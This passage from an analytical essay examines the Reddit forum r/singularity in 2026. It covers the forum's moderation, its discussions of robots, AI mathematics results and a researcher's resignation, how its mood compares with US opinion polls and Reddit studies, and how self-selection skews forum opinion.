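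Zhang and colleagues also left out comments, where someone who posts hopefully about AI will meet most of the hostility. The Hive Index lists "Hate" and "Tired" among r/singularity's popular topics, but these might well include posts that aren't hostile to AI, such as one by someone who hates waiting for the next model.

Repetition is a better argument for the rule than rudeness. Even civil objections can make a forum useless for some purposes if every thread about a new medicine turns into one about whether AI should exist. Cryptizard made this kind of complaint in 2023, about dozens of posts making the same case. Saving moderators' time is another argument for the rule. Reagle recounts in *Community fission* that Female Dating Strategy, a women's forum that left Reddit, gave as one of its reasons that hostile users reported so many posts that its moderators couldn't keep up.

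Rules like this can extend to what people do in other forums. Reagle also describes a woman whom Female Dating Strategy banned automatically after she commented in an unrelated subreddit, where she had disputed the idea that men can't be victims of sexual assault. People on both sides of the AI dispute have had the same idea, though such bans punish those most likely to have heard both arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that moderators of an anti-AI forum banned pro-AI users by hand in 2023 because the bots that usually did it were down, and that a member of a pro-AI forum asked in 2026 why it had no such bot.

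How separation changes a group is less certain. Savvas Zannettou, who studied the Trump supporters of r/The_Donald after they moved to their own website, found that they became more active and more toxic. But they had left Reddit altogether, while members of r/accelerate can still easily read r/singularity on the same site. A group can also keep its critics when it moves. The stated purpose of The Motte, a discussion forum that left Reddit in 2022, is to test ideas among people who don't share the same biases.

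The main drawback of keeping objectors out is that mistakes last longer. Northcliff jeered at SoylentRox's claim about the covid vaccine, and a forum for accelerationists might well have removed the comment. But SoylentRox replied to it by lowering the claimed figure from millions of lives to hundreds of thousands.

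## The forum's mood in 2026 compared with opinion polls

r/singularity still had plenty of doubters in 2026, and they argued with the enthusiasts about robots, money and mathematics. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem* describes one month of this in spring. It is one newsletter writer's reading of the forum. The writer, who signs as Chimph, chose both the themes and the comments that illustrate them.

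Robots were the most prominent theme, with 26 posts that drew more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments. A robot had just beaten a human half-marathon time. Members enjoyed such feats but also wanted robots to be useful. One member was unmoved by an acrobatic trick from Boston Dynamics' Atlas and asked to see it "doing laundry and folding clothes". In a thread about drones and ground robots capturing enemy positions, another member thought that terminators were still far off but that a new era of warfare had begun.

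The 26 posts would make up roughly 1% of a month's posts at the forum's average rate between late 2022 and mid-2025, which was about 82 a day. They stood out because people upvoted them, which is easy to do with a video of a running robot.

A thread about Sam Altman and universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, turned into an argument about who would own the machines. One member wrote that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and wanted many more people to own the world's businesses. Chimph thinks the forum's economic worries are shifting from income to ownership. That may be right, but one month is too short to show a shift, and PhilosophusFuturum's opponent was already warning about concentrated power in January 2023.

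Members also argued about what counts as evidence of progress, including whether a mathematical result produced with a model's help should change their estimates of when AGI will arrive. In a thread about a DeepMind researcher's views on consciousness, one commenter said sarcastically that a long career in the field evidently counted for less than Redditors' opinions.

Generative AI Newsroom's *r/singularity 24h High-Signal Summary* (2026), an unsigned daily digest, allows a partial check on Chimph. Eight of the twenty summaries published between 26 March and 14 April mention robots, and fifteen mention Anthropic or its model Claude. Robots look less dominant there than in Chimph's account, though the two may cover different weeks.

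Forum members argued about the evidence for AI's capabilities. On 26 March, the main subject was the launch and methodology of ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares AI models with people. Three weeks later, Generative AI Newsroom listed a widely discussed thread about a change to the test's human baseline, which affected what the models' scores meant. But the busiest thread about AI capabilities on 29 March was about an unconfirmed rumour of an "architectural breakthrough" at Anthropic.

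### Mathematics, a resignation and September's new members

AI models took on harder mathematics during the year. In late March members compared AI results on the 2025 and 2026 American mathematical olympiads, according to Generative AI Newsroom. By 10 April they were discussing a report that an internal OpenAI model had solved five more Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In May another OpenAI model overturned a belief about one of the best-known Erdős problems, posed in 1946, according to AINews (2026).

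Then in September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, explains that this resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. (A singularity in this sense is a point where a solution breaks down, and has nothing to do with the forum's name.)

Latent Space's *not much happened today* (2026) lists five Reddit threads about the result in a roundup that pools r/singularity with eight other forums. The two threads about OpenAI's conduct drew more than half of the activity across the five. One was about a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleging that OpenAI had pressed him over authorship. Enthusiasm for AI and dislike of an AI company can evidently appear side by side. Summaries can also easily misjudge a mood. The roundup describes comments on one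 thread as mostly sceptical and quotes "wait till it solves real math problems", which was probably a joke about sceptics, since the post was about a Millennium Prize problem.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news in the same week. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Jan Leike's similar post in May 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

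It is much less clear how r/singularity took Coxon's warning. Latent Space found people on X divided between those who called for stronger oversight and those who suspected a publicity campaign. None of the nine threads in its roundup of r/singularity and the other general AI forums was about Coxon, but nine threads from one day are too few to conclude that the forum ignored him. In April, a post about the AI Safety Institute's findings on Claude Mythos Preview had been among the most discussed of its day, so members did read about safety.

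The Hive Index shows that r/singularity gained 39,000 members in September, about twice as many as usual. In the other eleven months from December 2025 to November 2026, it gained between 14,000 and 22,000 a month, with an average of about 18,000. Coxon's post and the Navier–Stokes result came so close together that a monthly count can't separate their effects. Reddit might also have recommended the forum to more people that month. The extra 21,000 or so members were only about half a percent of the total, and the monthly gain fell back to 17,000 in October.

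In November, 20 of the 67 posts that The Hive Index sorts by label were memes or "shitposting" (deliberately silly posts). Several were about Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and it is hard to tell what position on AI these jokes express.

### What the polls found

Poll respondents are much gloomier about AI than commenters in the forum's robot threads. AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

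A single poll's result can depend heavily on its wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of five surveys. It also reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That 73% could include people who think extinction very unlikely but are still somewhat concerned about it.

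People also have more immediate complaints. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In three separate trackers, opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are harder to compare. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2047. The assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes the possibility that AI doesn't get there this century. On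 the other hand, the panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result.

The closest thing to a figure for r/singularity is a 2023 remark by the user MistakeNotOk6203 that people there commonly expected AGI before 2040, and perhaps before 2030. If that was still true in 2026, members expected AGI at least seven years before the panel expected its own milestone. But AGI can mean several things on the forum, some of them easier to achieve than the panel's milestone of beating nearly all professionals at everything. A fair comparison would need the forum's yearly prediction threads, and even those would include only people who choose to give a date.

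### Other AI forums

Two large studies of Reddit seem to conflict on whether people who discuss AI like it. Pessianzadeh and colleagues classed 31% of 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits as trusting generative AI and 26% as distrusting it. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) found that 38% of posts from 20 subreddits were negative about the AI model they named and 20% were positive.

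r/singularity is not one of those 20. The researchers looked for forums about particular companies and products, such as r/ClaudeAI and r/grok, and more than two-thirds of their posts came from r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues included r/singularity, but it supplied only 9,111 posts, or 4% of the total, compared with 109,448 from r/ChatGPT. They don't report trust and distrust separately for r/singularity, and little can be inferred about it from the overall trust share of 31%. That share is possible even if all 9,111 posts were trusting, in which case the other 38 forums had a trust share of 28%, or if none were, in which case the others had 32%.

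Their filters also removed many of the posts that make r/singularity distinctive. The filters dropped posts without body text, which would include a bare link to a news story, and kept only those with a keyword such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The keywords did not include "AGI" or "superintelligence". About 12% of r/singularity's posts passed the filters, compared with 13 of 128,322 posts from r/technology.

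Pessianzadeh and colleagues looked for trust, meaning an expectation that generative AI or its makers will be reliable, competent or honest. One of their examples is someone using ChatGPT to make a physics cheat sheet. Rahimzadeh and colleagues instead looked for approval or disapproval of a named model. A complaint about subscription prices could be negative about ChatGPT without showing any distrust of it.

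The studies also cover different periods. Pessianzadeh and colleagues stopped at the end of June 2025, while Rahimzadeh and colleagues continued to December and so included the backlash when OpenAI replaced older models with GPT-5. In their data, negative posts rose from 27% of those about OpenAI's models in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, and fell from 49% to 27% of those about Anthropic's over two years. Much of what these studies record is therefore satisfaction with particular products. Neither measures opinion on whether AI should develop faster, which can differ from trust in a product, since a person who fears superintelligence may still fully trust ChatGPT with a cheat sheet.

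### Does the forum match public opinion?

People who vote on r/singularity probably don't share the US public's view of the speed of AI development. In AP-NORC's poll, eight people thought AI was developing too fast for each one who thought it too slow. If the forum's voters were divided like that and voted accordingly, calls for a slowdown would fill its front page. Neither Chimph nor Generative AI Newsroom describes such a front page. The test is imperfect, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can still upvote a robot running a half-marathon. The poll also covers only US adults, while people from anywhere can join the forum.

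Attitudes to data centres suggest a similar gap. By spring, most Americans opposed them. Generative AI Newsroom summarised r/singularity's discussion of them in early April as being about shortages of power and supplies that were holding back construction. Forum members may have seen these shortages as bad news, while people living near a proposed site may have welcomed them.

A gap like this is to be expected because members of a forum about the singularity select themselves, whereas AP-NORC chooses whom to poll. Suppose that people who think AI is moving too slowly are ten times as likely to join as people who think it is moving too fast, and that everyone else is three times as likely. Suppose also that members who think AI is moving too slowly are twice as likely as other members to post or comment.

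| Group | Too fast | Too slow | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (AP-NORC) | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Forum members (invented rates) | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Forum writers (invented rates) | 21% | 52% | 27% |

An opinion that one adult in twelve holds becomes the majority view among the writers, although nobody has persuaded anyone of anything. In general, if a share *p* of the public holds a view and people with that view join at a rate *r*, their share of the forum is

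*p* × *r* / (the sum of *p* × *r* over all views)

The real rates are unknown, so nobody can run the formula backwards to recover public opinion from the forum.

Most members also say nothing. The average robotics post in Chimph's month had about 1,850 upvotes, or one for every 2,200 members. Even if each of the 48,000 upvotes came from a different member, the voters would make up 1.2% of the membership.

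Vote ranking also adds luck. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people stop weighing their own judgment and copy what others have visibly done. Almost arbitrary events can start one. On Reddit, a few early upvotes can lift a post to where more people see it, and some of them may take its score as a reason to agree. Two equally popular opinions could therefore rank far apart because one got more upvotes in its first half-hour.

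### Whether it moves first

A biased sample can still show changes in opinion. With the invented joining rates, the ratio of "too slow" to "too fast" among members is always ten times the ratio among the public. If the public's ratio changed, the forum's would change in proportion, as long as the joining rates stayed the same. But those rates have probably changed a lot, since the forum's growth collapsed in 2025 and r/accelerate now offers the most enthusiastic accelerationists an alternative.

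The forum would be a bellwether in the stronger sense only if its opinion shifted before the public's. The best evidence for this is its reaction to the resignations from OpenAI. Analog_AI called the loss of the company's top safety people bad news in May 2024, more than two years before Coxon's warning reached a mass audience.

That shows early attention to the subject, which is unsurprising in a forum about AI. Early attention would help a forecaster only if the forum's worries usually became the public's, and many things that excite r/singularity, such as the rumour about Anthropic's architecture, may never reach the public. Lichtenberg also offers a more ordinary explanation for Coxon's reach, which is that the fight over data centres had already turned many people against the industry and made them readier to listen.

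The membership figures don't suggest that interest in r/singularity ran ahead of public attention either. The forum gained the fewest members of the year in August, and the jump came in September, when the wider public was also paying attention. If interest had risen earlier, one might expect more people to have joined before Coxon's post.

### What accelerationists think

r/singularity contains accelerationists, but its front page mixes their votes with those of people who want robots to do the laundry and people who fear that twenty owners will end up with everything. Chimph found that the old fight between accelerationists and sceptics had become messier, with members arguing over the evidence itself. An upvote on a thread about Erdős problems doesn't show which side the voter is on, or whether the voter has one.

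Reactions to a July 2026 letter show why it is better to ask people directly about the pace of AI development than to infer their views from their enthusiasm. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces several responses. According to one, almost everyone who signed wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence and a singularity in 2027. A commenter called Nick wrote that many on the "pro" side expect a far stranger world soon, and would like it to arrive slightly later, once people can control it better. Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, said Nick had described what most signatories he knew thought.

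Someone with Nick's "pro" view would fit in on r/singularity and might upvote every post about robots, but r/accelerate's moderators could reasonably call that person a "decel" (someone who wants to slow AI development). r/accelerate is therefore the more direct place to look for accelerationist opinion, although its bans make it harder to tell how many people share that opinion.
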